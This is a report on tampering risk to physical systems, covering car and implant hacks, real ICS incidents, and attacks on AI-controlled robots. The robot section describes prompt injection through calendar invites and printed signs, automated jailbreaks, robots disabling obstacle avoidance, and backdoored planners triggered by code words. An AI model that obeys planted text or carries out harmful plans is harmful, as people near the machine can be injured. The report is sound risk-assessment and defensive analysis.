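Valasek and Miller describe more limited control in their paper. They disabled the brakes and turned the steering wheel with commands meant for mechanics, which most of the car's computers ignore above 5 to 10 miles an hour. The Jeep also resisted in ways the Prius had not. When its brake controller received false orders to brake that contradicted the genuine signals, it switched off automatic collision braking instead of obeying. They put little effort into defeating such checks, so a more determined attacker might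 have got further. Not all cars restrict commands by speed. At the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2025, researchers from the security firm PCAutomotive showed that they could remotely turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, even while it was moving.

Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had known about the open connection since an outside tester found it in January 2014, according to the company's chronology, FCA US (2015). New cars began to receive a fix in July 2014, but owners of older ones had to wait until July 2015, when publication was imminent. The phone company then blocked the route across its network. The US road safety regulator still asked for a safety recall, although the company had found no injuries and no real intrusions. Fiat Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles but denied that the vulnerability was legally a safety defect.

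NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) summarises the regulator's inquiry, which was unusual because it looked for harm outside the demonstration. Investigators found 30 reports in which owners said hacking had caused, or might have caused, a theft or a malfunction. Most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning. Three involved engine stalls and one involved sudden acceleration, but none involved the steering and braking effects that Valasek and Miller had shown, and the investigators could not confirm any hacking. Owners had submitted 26 of the 30 reports after the *Wired* article appeared, so the number of reports probably reflects publicity more than attacks.

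With no confirmed attacks among 1.4 million vehicles, the true rate was probably below about two attacks per million cars a year, if the cars had been on the road for an average of one year each. This estimate assumes that somebody would have recognised an attack. It also assumes that attacks are independent, but someone who could reach one Jeep over the phone network could have reached thousands.

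There is better evidence that the remedy worked. Valasek and Miller scanned the car's network connections before and after the software update, and found eight open before it and none after. They did not study the update closely, but an outside security evaluation also checked the fixes, and NHTSA concluded that the fixes appeared to have removed the remote route to the vehicle controls. By July 2017 the company had fixed 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

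### An implant and simulated patients

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio with a device called a programmer, so the patient does not need another operation. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested one model, a Medtronic Maximo introduced in the US in 2003. The team included a practising cardiologist.

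In bench tests without a patient, the team used its own radio equipment to read the name and diagnosis stored in the defibrillator, change or switch off its treatments, and make it deliver a shock. The team also found that an outsider could keep the device communicating, which might run down its battery. A patient can die if a needed shock does not come, and an unnecessary shock can harm a heart that is beating normally. An attacker with a genuine device programmer needed no technical skill, because the programmers the team examined had no controls limiting their use to authorised staff.

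All of this worked from a few centimetres away. The team did not try to extend the range, so the results apply to someone standing right next to the patient, though newer implants were already using a radio band meant for longer distances. The researchers knew of no patient harmed by an attack on an implant. They deliberately described no attack scenarios, which was considerate towards patients but leaves the reader to judge how plausible an attack would be.

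Halperin and colleagues built prototype defences. One sounds an audible warning when someone starts a sensitive exchange with the implant, and another requires any device contacting the implant to prove its identity. Both run on power from the incoming radio signal, so they don't drain the implant's battery, which can only be replaced by surgery. The team designed the warning partly to address a conflict it had noticed earlier between keeping strangers out and letting an emergency doctor in. A patient who hears the alarm can walk away from an attacker, but the alarm doesn't stop an unfamiliar doctor from treating an unconscious patient.

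Hospital staff might act as a protection layer if they notice that a device is misbehaving and treat the patient accordingly. In a study published in 2019, the physicians Christian Dameff and Jeffrey Tully and their colleagues tested this in three simulated emergencies. Doctors treated simulated patients whose medical devices had supposedly been hacked in ways that earlier security research had shown to be possible, and did not recognise the devices as the cause. The study had only three scenarios, designed for teaching, so it cannot establish a failure rate. It suggests that a risk model should not assume that clinicians will identify tampering, although a doctor can sometimes stabilise a patient without knowing what went wrong.

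### From a demonstration to a risk

These tests stop at different points on the way from a network to an injury, and they leave different safeguards in place.

| Test | Did the testers get in from outside? | Safeguards that could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora generator, 2007 | No, they already had access to the relay | The usual electrical protection, which acted too late |
| Defibrillator, 2008 | Yes, by radio from a few centimetres | None, because there was no patient or doctor |
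| University car, 2010 | No, they plugged in a laptop | The driver, who could not override the commands |
| University cars, 2011 | Yes, from any distance | Not tested: the joint command only sounded a chime |
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes, over the mobile network | Speed limits and conflict checks, which blocked some commands |
| Simulated emergencies, 2019 | No, the organisers staged the hack | Clinicians, who did not identify the cause |

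The formula for isolating a shutdown system includes *g*, the intruder's chance of taking control, and *d*, the chance of getting past the automatic protection. Tests like these show that *g* is not zero, and Aurora shows the same for *d*. A single success is enough to refute a manufacturer who claims that an attack is impossible, but it is a poor guide to how large either number is. It also gives no information about *λ*, the number of intrusions a year, because that depends on who wants to hurt people this way, and testers break in for pay or out of curiosity.

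Repeating a test after a fix can show that the fix blocks the route the testers used, but it can't rule out other routes. It also tends to miss any harm the fix causes, such as locking a doctor out of a device, because the testers are looking for ways to break in.

Published demonstrations are also a biased sample. Valasek and Miller chose the Jeep because it looked easy to attack and fitted their budget. Idaho National Laboratory chose a failure that it already knew to be destructive, because earlier demonstrations had not impressed decision-makers. Failed attempts seldom appear in print. Suppose 20 teams each attack a different model of car, and each has a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent, and the public will probably hear only about the successful attacks. Those cars are vulnerable, but a reader who took them as typical would overestimate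 the chance of success tenfold.

Testers could correct for this selection bias by choosing models at random and publishing every result, including failed attacks. That would be expensive, and a team that spends a year failing to break into a car has little reason to write it up. Valasek and Miller at least reported which of the Jeep's checks had blocked their attacks, and those pages are more useful for estimating risk than the demonstration that left the Jeep in a ditch.

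## Tests on machines controlled by AI

Valasek and Miller had to break into the Jeep's computers to interfere with its brakes, but a machine controlled by AI can go wrong without a break-in. Its behaviour depends on what its cameras and microphones pick up, and anyone nearby can change that.

The pump controller in a chemical plant compares a reading with a set point that an engineer chose. In an AI system, a program called a model makes part of the decision, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit examples that its developers supply. Even if the model recognises stop signs very reliably, its developers can't list exactly which features it relies on, so they can't predict every altered sign it will miss.

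Some robots use a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and often images, as a planner. The model takes the owner's request and a description of the surroundings, and returns a list of actions for the robot to carry out. These models have a further weakness, which is that they receive the request and the description together and can't reliably distinguish the owner's words from words on a poster on the wall.

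An altered sign or a misleading poster tampers with the machine's inputs. A check of the machine's files would find nothing wrong, and a strong password would make no difference. (Attackers also use AI to break into ordinary industrial controllers, but there the AI is only the intruder's tool.)

### Altered traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition, using printed signs in real driving conditions. Most other studies attacked models built for research and often reported high success rates. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three of the published methods on commercial cars.

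The researchers borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each method of altering a sign was meant to hide it from the car's camera, and they made two versions of each method for stop signs and for 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so this gave 30 combinations of car and altered sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park.

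The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. With altered signs, 28 of the 30 combinations failed to fool the car on any of the three runs. The other two worked on all three runs, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. One method that had worked 89.8 per cent of the time in its original paper did not work on any of the cars.

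Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remembered signs. Wang and colleagues showed them a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and the cars still responded to it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach. Suppose the car checks for a sign 20 times, and an altered sign escapes detection 90 per cent of the time at each check. If the checks are independent, the sign escapes all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. The car's memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the car has to register it only once.

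The memory is useful in ordinary driving, because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view. It also happens to protect against hidden signs, but it makes false ones more effective. The team tested only hidden signs on the cars, so the low success rate may not hold for false ones. They also measured what the car displayed to its driver, not how the car moved. A driver who is watching the road can still see the stop sign.

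Researchers have altered other objects too. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes an umbrella that makes a drone fly too close to the person it is following. The attacker holding the umbrella is presumably the person in most danger.

### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in text or images that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, did this to Google's Gemini assistant by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. After the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened the windows, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights. The devices were real, but the researchers attacked only their own accounts.

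Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed, most of them digital, as high to critical risks. Each rating combines an attack's impact with its "likelihood", which measures how little equipment, skill, time and inside knowledge the attack needs, not how often anyone tries it. A "very likely" attack is therefore an easy one. For safety alone, they rated the attack that opened a window "severe", because a burglar might climb in, and those on the boiler and lights "moderate". They reserved "critical" for outcomes that could kill, such as someone hijacking a moving car.

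Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added filters and made the assistant ask users to confirm more of the sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that such measures would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

Written signs can also mislead a robot into acting dangerously. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, simulated a drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign on that roof marked it as safe.

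The researchers then printed signs for a real robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often two models gave the wrong command.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL, an open model | 17% | 54% | 42% |

Burbano and colleagues define success as a command that makes the vehicle move forward and collide. However, they describe scoring photographs taken from the vehicle under different conditions, so the percentages probably count commands and not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a crash, but it still commanded the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe.

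Simple signs often failed. The high success rates came from signs whose wording and appearance the team had refined by computer against the same models it was attacking. Cameras also misread text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of prompt injection in teams of robots, avoided misreadings by feeding the text directly to the models, so it describes its success rates as an upper bound.

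At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 tested a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, with Google's robotics models. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team used only the robot's own camera and microphone to influence it. One printed code contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. The Russian headline says that the robot attacked someone, but the article reports only that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably, and it mentions no injury or success rate.

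A robot's user can also give the dangerous order. Most language models refuse openly harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" is a way of wording the request so that the model complies. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues built a program called RoboPAIR that finds such wordings automatically (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024). They tried seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, five times per task. Plain requests succeeded in 5 of the 35 attempts on a driving model, 1 on a wheeled robot and 3 on the Go2. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 on each system.

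The three perfect scores mean different things. The driving model only wrote plans in response to video clips, and no car moved. The Go2 did move, but for its "bomb delivery" it walked one metre and sat down, without carrying a bomb. Robey and colleagues point out that walking forward is harmful only if somebody is in the way. This makes it hard to prevent harm by teaching the model to refuse, since the model would have to recognise danger in its surroundings as well as in the words.

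### Taking over connected robots

A robot with a wireless connection can have the same weaknesses as the Jeep. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways of taking full control of the computer that moves the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. One of them started over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to anyone with a valid account, without checking that the account owned that robot. Laflamme also tested whether the attack could spread from robot to robot, but only with two robots in one room.

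Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says robot software released in September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this. The ownership check is an ordinary security measure, and it closed the demonstrated Bluetooth route without any change to the AI.

The company's robots had earlier flaws too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists one that let attackers send commands to several Unitree models over Bluetooth, and another that let strangers watch through the older Go1's cameras without logging in. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1 sent data about its condition to outside servers every 300 seconds, which breaches confidentiality but does not by itself injure anyone.

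Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a walking robot that armed forces use, could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without a password. Another flaw could prevent the real operator from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

The same article describes a public database of such flaws that a group of hackers launched in December 2026. Of 255 entries about robots, the group judged that 81, or 32 per cent, could seriously affect physical safety. This is a share of known flaws, so it doesn't measure what share of robots is dangerous. The group stresses that the figure is its own analysis and does not describe proven attacks. The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255 entries.

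An intruder can sometimes interfere with a robot without breaking into it. Many robots send their camera images to a language model in a data centre and receive commands in return. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes how an intruder on this connection could alter the images or the commands. Conventional security helps here too, since the message authentication codes that detect forged messages in a factory would also detect these changes.

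### Poisoned training

Companies often train a general model further for a particular kitchen or warehouse. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) secretly taught a robot planner to produce harmful plans whenever a request contained certain code words. They changed only a small set of numbers added to the main model to adapt it to household tasks.

In tests on seven models, the code words produced the harmful steps in 97 to 100 per cent of requests. Without a code word, at least 99.4 per cent of requests produced no harm. In a household simulator, the poisoned planners completed everyday tasks about as often as clean ones, so a buyer who tried out the robot first would probably notice nothing.

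All these figures are for written plans. The team also ran a poisoned planner on a real robot arm. When asked for an apple, the robot instead carried out a plan to cut a toy hand with a toy knife.

To do this to someone else's robot, an attacker would need to supply the training data or have access to the training, and later get a code word into a request. A supplier or an insider could do both more easily than a stranger. A digital signature on the model would not help, because it shows only that nobody has changed the weights since the company signed them. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the same researchers have designed a defence, also based on a language model, which they say could catch such a plan before the robot acts.

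Someone with a copy of a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An attacker would have gained little from this with the robots that Robey and colleagues tested in 2024, because rewording a request was enough to get past the refusals.

### Limits that the AI cannot switch off

The pressurised vessel's relief valve worked whatever happened to the controller. Robots can have similar protections, such as a speed cap in the motor controller, an emergency stop or a bumper that cuts the power on contact, but few of the tests examined them.

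| Test | Real equipment? | What the testers measured | Limits outside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, altered signs | Yes, cars at 5 mph | The sign on the car's display | The driver, whose reaction the team did not test |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone | No | Landing on the wrong roof | Not part of the test |
| Burbano and colleagues, vehicle | Yes | Probably the command to proceed | Not part of the test |
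| Nassi and colleagues, home devices | Yes | Windows, boiler and lights responding | Not part of the test |
| Robey and colleagues, driving model | No | A dangerous plan in words | None, because there was no car |
| Robey and colleagues, robot dog | Yes | The movement requested | Obstacle avoidance, which a command could switch off |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, robot arm | Yes, in one demonstration | Harmful steps in the plan | Toy knife and toy hand |

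The clearest result came from the Go2 robot dog, whose language model could turn off the system that detects and avoids obstacles. When Robey and colleagues worded a request so that the model did this, the dog collided with whatever was in its path. Two years later, according to Antipov, BT6 also found a command that disabled obstacle avoidance. A risk assessor who counted obstacle avoidance as an independent protection layer would therefore have overestimated the robot's safety. Tantawy and colleagues warned of the same error for a shutdown system that relies on the controller.

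The wheeled robot in the 2024 study had a better design in principle, because its language model could choose where to go but could not adjust the sensors or override the conventional software that controlled movement. RoboPAIR still succeeded in all 35 attempts, so this separation did not prevent the model from choosing harmful goals. The separation would help protect people if the lower-level software also blocked commands to drive into them, but that is a separate design decision.

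Mechanical limits do not prevent every injury either. Limiting the force of a robot arm makes its blows less harmful, but a sharp knife can cut with very little force. Stopping a robot can also be unsafe. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on defending robots against hijacking, cites work in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped. A stopped robot is a nuisance in a warehouse but could be dangerous on a railway crossing.

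### Collisions without tampering

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not predict her path correctly. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's system disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

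In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and moved the taxi towards the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries.

Better security would not have prevented either collision, because it would only have protected the same faulty software. Limits independent of that software might have helped. The emergency braking that Uber disabled was designed for situations like Herzberg's, and a sensor that detected a person under the taxi could have kept it from moving. Both would also help against an attacker who couldn't switch them off.

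The two collisions show that automated machines have injured people by accident, but two cases are too few to estimate what share of injuries is accidental. The laboratory tests don't establish that attacks have injured members of the public, because the testers attacked only their own or borrowed equipment.

### How much of the risk can tamper protection reach?

Conventional security helps most against remote takeover. Passwords, ownership checks and authenticated messages directly address the flaws in the G1, the Vision 60 and the connection to a data centre. They help less against poisoned training data, because the company also has to know where its data came from, and very little against a printed sign.

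Defences against malicious signs can create other dangers. Burbano and colleagues note that a robot could ignore all written text, or accept instructions only from people it can identify. But an automated car has to obey a road worker holding a sign, even if it has no record of that person. A filter that prevented attacks might also reject the worker's sign and cause a collision.

The figures from their robotic vehicle allow a rough estimate of what is at stake. Let *b* be the chance that the model wrongly drives at an obstacle when there is no hostile sign, *a* the chance when there is one, and *p* the share of obstacles that carry such a sign. Perfect protection against signs would remove this share of the wrong commands:

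*p*(*a* − *b*) / [*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)].

Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 carries a hostile sign, an invented figure that is probably too high. GPT-4o's rate of wrong commands is 4.3 per cent without a sign (*b* = 0.043) and 87.8 per cent with one on the obstacle (*a* = 0.878), so perfect protection would remove about 2 per cent of its wrong commands. For InternVL it would remove about 0.2 per cent. For attacks to cause half of the wrong commands, about one obstacle in 20 would have to carry a sign for GPT-4o, and almost one in two for InternVL. The experiments are small, and GPT-4o's error rate without a sign is especially uncertain, but at the assumed rate of one sign per 1,000 obstacles, ordinary mistakes far outnumber those caused by attacks.

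The result depends heavily on how often the machine makes mistakes without tampering, and no company could sell a car that drove towards one in every 25 obstacles. If a better model made that mistake once in a million times, and signs still fooled it as often as they fooled GPT-4o, more than 99 per cent of its wrong commands would come from signs. Tamper protection therefore becomes more important as ordinary errors become rarer, unless the improvements also make the model harder to fool. In these experiments, GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign but was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads better.

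## Case reports of attacks that reached physical equipment

Reports of real attacks are some of the only evidence of how a plant's protection layers, such as alarms, relief valves and staff, perform when somebody is trying to do damage. Testers choose which machine to attack and stop before anyone gets hurt, while real attackers have their own motives and face whatever protection the plant has.

### Sewage in Maroochy Shire, 2000

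Maroochy Shire, a coastal district in Queensland, Australia, used a new radio system to control 142 sewage pumping stations. Early in 2000, pumps began stopping when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with some of the stations.

The engineers first suspected faults in the installation. One of them then studied the radio messages and concluded that somebody was sending false ones. He gave a pumping station a new identification number, so any later message using the old number had to be fake.

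The sender was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for the contractor. He had resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down. Police stopped his car in April 2000 and found a laptop, a two-way radio and a controller of the type used in the pumping stations. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

The engineer Joe Weiss and Marshall Abrams of MITRE, a US research organisation, reconstructed the case in 2008. They found that Boden had sent commands on at least 46 occasions and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black. No injuries were reported, but the ISO/IEC definition of harm includes damage to the environment, so the tampering did cause harm.

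The alarms should have limited the spills, but they reported over the same radio system that Boden was using, so he could disable them along with the pumps. A firewall against outsiders would have made little difference, since he had the right equipment and knew how the system worked. If the system had used message authentication codes, it would have rejected his commands, provided that the contractor changed the secret key when Boden left.

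### Centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet is a computer worm that security companies discovered in 2010. It infected computers in many countries but did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers that matched the one at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment centrifuges spin uranium gas in a thin rotor, and those at Natanz normally turned about 1,064 times a second.

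The security company Symantec found that the code raised the frequency of the motor drives to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, which brought the rotors close to the speed at which they break. About 27 days later, the code slowed the rotors almost to a standstill for 50 minutes and then restored their normal speed.

The operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Ralph Langner, a German control systems specialist, explained in 2013 that the screens displayed values from the controller's memory, which the controller's ordinary program updated. Stuxnet suspended that program during the attack, so the memory kept the last normal values.

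An older version of Stuxnet had attacked the protection system at the Natanz plant. Centrifuges there broke often, and this system closed valves around a failing machine so that the others could keep running. According to Langner, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves that should have stayed open, which raised the pressure. The plant could also vent excess pressure, but unlike a spring-loaded relief valve, its venting system depended on electronic sensors and controllers. Langner thought the attackers had tampered with those as well.

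The extent of the damage is less certain than how the worm worked. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. It inferred this from international inspectors' counts, and some of those machines would have broken anyway. No injuries were reported, though Iran published little about the plant.

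Taking the controllers off the internet would not have helped, because Stuxnet could travel on USB sticks and in engineers' project files. Controllers that accepted only signed programs would have been harder to attack, but Stuxnet's makers had signed its Windows components with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. A speed gauge wired directly to the rotors would have revealed the attack however the worm got in.

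### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017 intruders put malicious software known as Triton into the safety instrumented system of an oil refinery, which press reports place in Saudi Arabia. It was the first malware found in such a system outside a laboratory. Disabling a safety instrumented system removes the barrier that would stop an accident, but does not cause one by itself.

The refinery used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Each has three processors that run the same program and compare results to detect a fault in any one of them. The attackers reached an engineering workstation connected to these controllers and tried to load their own code. On some controllers, the processors' copies of the program failed a consistency check, so the controllers shut the process down safely, as they do after any internal fault.

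This happened twice. After the first shutdown, in June, engineers blamed a mechanical problem. After the second, in August, investigators found the malware.

A check that engineers had designed for random hardware faults exposed a deliberate attack, but only because the attackers' code contained a mistake. NIST's warning that redundancy may not be enough against an attacker therefore still applies. Triton was meant to let the attackers change the safety program while the controller appeared to work normally, and a version without the mistake might have stayed in the controller for years.

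No injuries were reported. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute, alleging that the malware would have let the attackers damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, had also concluded that the attackers wanted more than a shutdown, because they kept trying to install working code when a simple command could have shut the plant down much earlier.

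The simplest way to have stopped the attack was to turn a key. Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that can block changes to the program, but staff had left it in the position that allows them. Turning the key would have cost nothing, although engineers would then have had to walk to the cabinet for every legitimate change. Separating the safety workstation from the other networks would have stopped the attackers earlier.

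### Refrigeration in France and elsewhere, 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French supermarkets and other large food retailers and raised their defrost settings to high temperatures. Large quantities of food spoiled, and fires broke out in at least 15 cases, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by the French government's cyber crisis centre. Other victims included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The attackers also reached equipment at some small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

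Many commercial freezers melt the ice on their cooling coils with an electric heater, which switches off when the coil reaches a set temperature. If someone sets that temperature far too high, the heater keeps running. The fires probably started this way, though CERT-FR does not describe the mechanism. A thermal cut-out disconnects an overheating heater without any signal from the controller, so it would protect the freezer as a relief valve protects a pressure vessel.

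Fifteen fires at 700 sites is about one for every 47 sites, and the true rate may be higher because 15 is a minimum. This is a rare estimate of conditional risk from a real attack instead of an engineer's judgment, but it applies only to this kind of equipment and these settings. CERT-FR mentions no injuries. The shops were presumably closed at that hour, so few people were near the freezers to be hurt or to notice smoke.

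The alarms failed in the same way as at Maroochy. The attackers changed the alarm thresholds along with the temperatures so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026).

The refrigeration systems were easy to break into. The security company Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems that anyone could reach over the internet on the day of the attack, about 1,700 of them in France. Most ran outdated software with known flaws. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, gives a lower count of just over 1,300 control pages, 85 per cent of them on outdated software, and reports that they had been publicly accessible for months. Removing the controllers from the open internet would have blocked this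 route. About half of the exposed French systems had gone offline by the following afternoon.

A second wave followed on the night of 1 November and affected around a dozen European countries, according to Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) also reports attempted attacks on British meat-processing plants. A Swedish supermarket reported that somebody had set its units to 50 °C. A butcher in Athens found a unit at 150 °C. A technician needed about two hours to regain control, but the owner said the meat was unharmed.

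That night somebody also set cold rooms at three sites of the French Blood Establishment to 110 °C, as James (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*. The rooms normally ran at about −30 °C and held blood samples and frozen plasma for transfusion. The blood service collects all of the country's civilian blood donations and supplies about 1,900 healthcare facilities. It said the attack had come through a refrigeration supplier.

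The service's own monitoring and alarms detected the change, and staff moved the products elsewhere before any deteriorated, according to the statement quoted in *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (Zorz, 2026). The service has not described how its alarms were connected, but they evidently did not depend on the thresholds that the attackers changed. This was the main difference from the supermarkets, where the attackers could raise the temperature and the alarm threshold together.

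Even if the alarms had failed, a patient would have come to harm only if staff had given someone the thawed plasma without noticing, or had thrown away so much that a hospital ran short.

Several security measures could have helped in November. In the ten days before the second wave, a security company saw attackers trying factory-default passwords on Danfoss controllers, so changing those passwords would have kept some attackers out. The blood service could also have restricted its supplier's remote access. A freezer has no obvious reason to accept a setting of 110 °C, and a fixed upper limit would have blocked the attacker's command. It would also block a technician's typing error.

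France blames the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC. CERT-FR cites shared servers, traces of Persian and a scanning tool that the unit regularly uses. Iran routinely denies such accusations. Martin (2026) points out in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the French report does not cover the November wave. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the refrigeration attacks on 4 November, but Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, considered their responsibility unproven.

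### Steel, electricity, heat and water

Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, described an attack on an unnamed steel mill in its 2014 annual report. The intruders tricked employees with emails, got into the office network and moved from there to the production network. So many control components failed that operators could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The one-paragraph account gives no date, mentions no injuries and leaves open whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace. Stricter separation of the two networks might have stopped them.

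Two attacks cut off electricity in Ukraine. In the first, in December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. They also damaged the devices that carried remote commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The intruders had logged in with stolen passwords, and requiring a second proof of identity for remote access would probably have kept them out.

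The December 2016 attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, and crews again restored power by hand. In 2019, Joe Slowik of Dragos re-examined the attack, which had looked like a smaller version of the first, and found that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays. The attempt failed because of errors in their code. If it had worked, crews hurrying to restore power might have reconnected unprotected lines and damaged equipment or injured someone.

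In January 2024, attackers tampered with heating controllers in Lviv, in western Ukraine. Dragos reported that their commands made the controllers misread temperatures, so the system pumped cold water to more than 600 apartment buildings. Repairs took almost two days, in sub-zero weather. The attackers had probably come in through a flaw in an internet-facing router, and little separated that router from the controllers.

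Nobody reported injuries in Lviv, but there seems to have been no systematic search for them. Cold raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes, mostly among old and sick people. A few extra cases would be hard to notice in a large city, and examining the controllers would not reveal them.

In April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and it stayed open for four hours before anyone noticed. It released about 497 litres a second more than the required minimum, or roughly 7.2 million litres in all. That is nine times the volume of sewage spilled at Maroochy, but it was clean water in a riverbed that could carry about 20,000 litres a second. The owner thought a weak password had let the intruders in. A stronger one would probably have prevented the incident, but it would not have reduced harm, because the water did no damage.

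On 29 December 2025, intruders carried out a more destructive attack in Poland. They targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a factory and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to a report by CERT Polska, the national response team. At the farms, they damaged the equipment that lets the grid operator monitor and control each site remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program that would have erased the computers, and customers kept their heat.

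CERT Polska found that some of the farms' devices had default passwords and that remote access required no second proof of identity. Correcting either might have protected the farms' equipment. The heating plant is more relevant to the slogan because a security measure there demonstrably stopped part of an attack during freezing weather. It is unknown whether the attack would otherwise have cut off the heat, or for how long.

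Less is known about a British power plant that went offline for four days in July 2026. A minister confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the suspicion that Iranian hackers were responsible to a newspaper's sources. The outage did not noticeably affect the country's electricity supply. Nobody has published how the intruders got in or what they changed, so the case adds little beyond another example of a shutdown without reported injuries.

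### Altered safety logic at American sites

Shahid Kaveh, the unit that France accuses, is better known as CyberAv3ngers. In late 2023 it broke into at least 75 controllers in the United States and mostly left political messages on their screens. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the group has since moved on to manipulating safety controls.

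IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) shows that Unit 42 took the finding about safety controls from US government reporting, so Unit 42 does not independently confirm it. The original source is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with several other agencies and updated in July.

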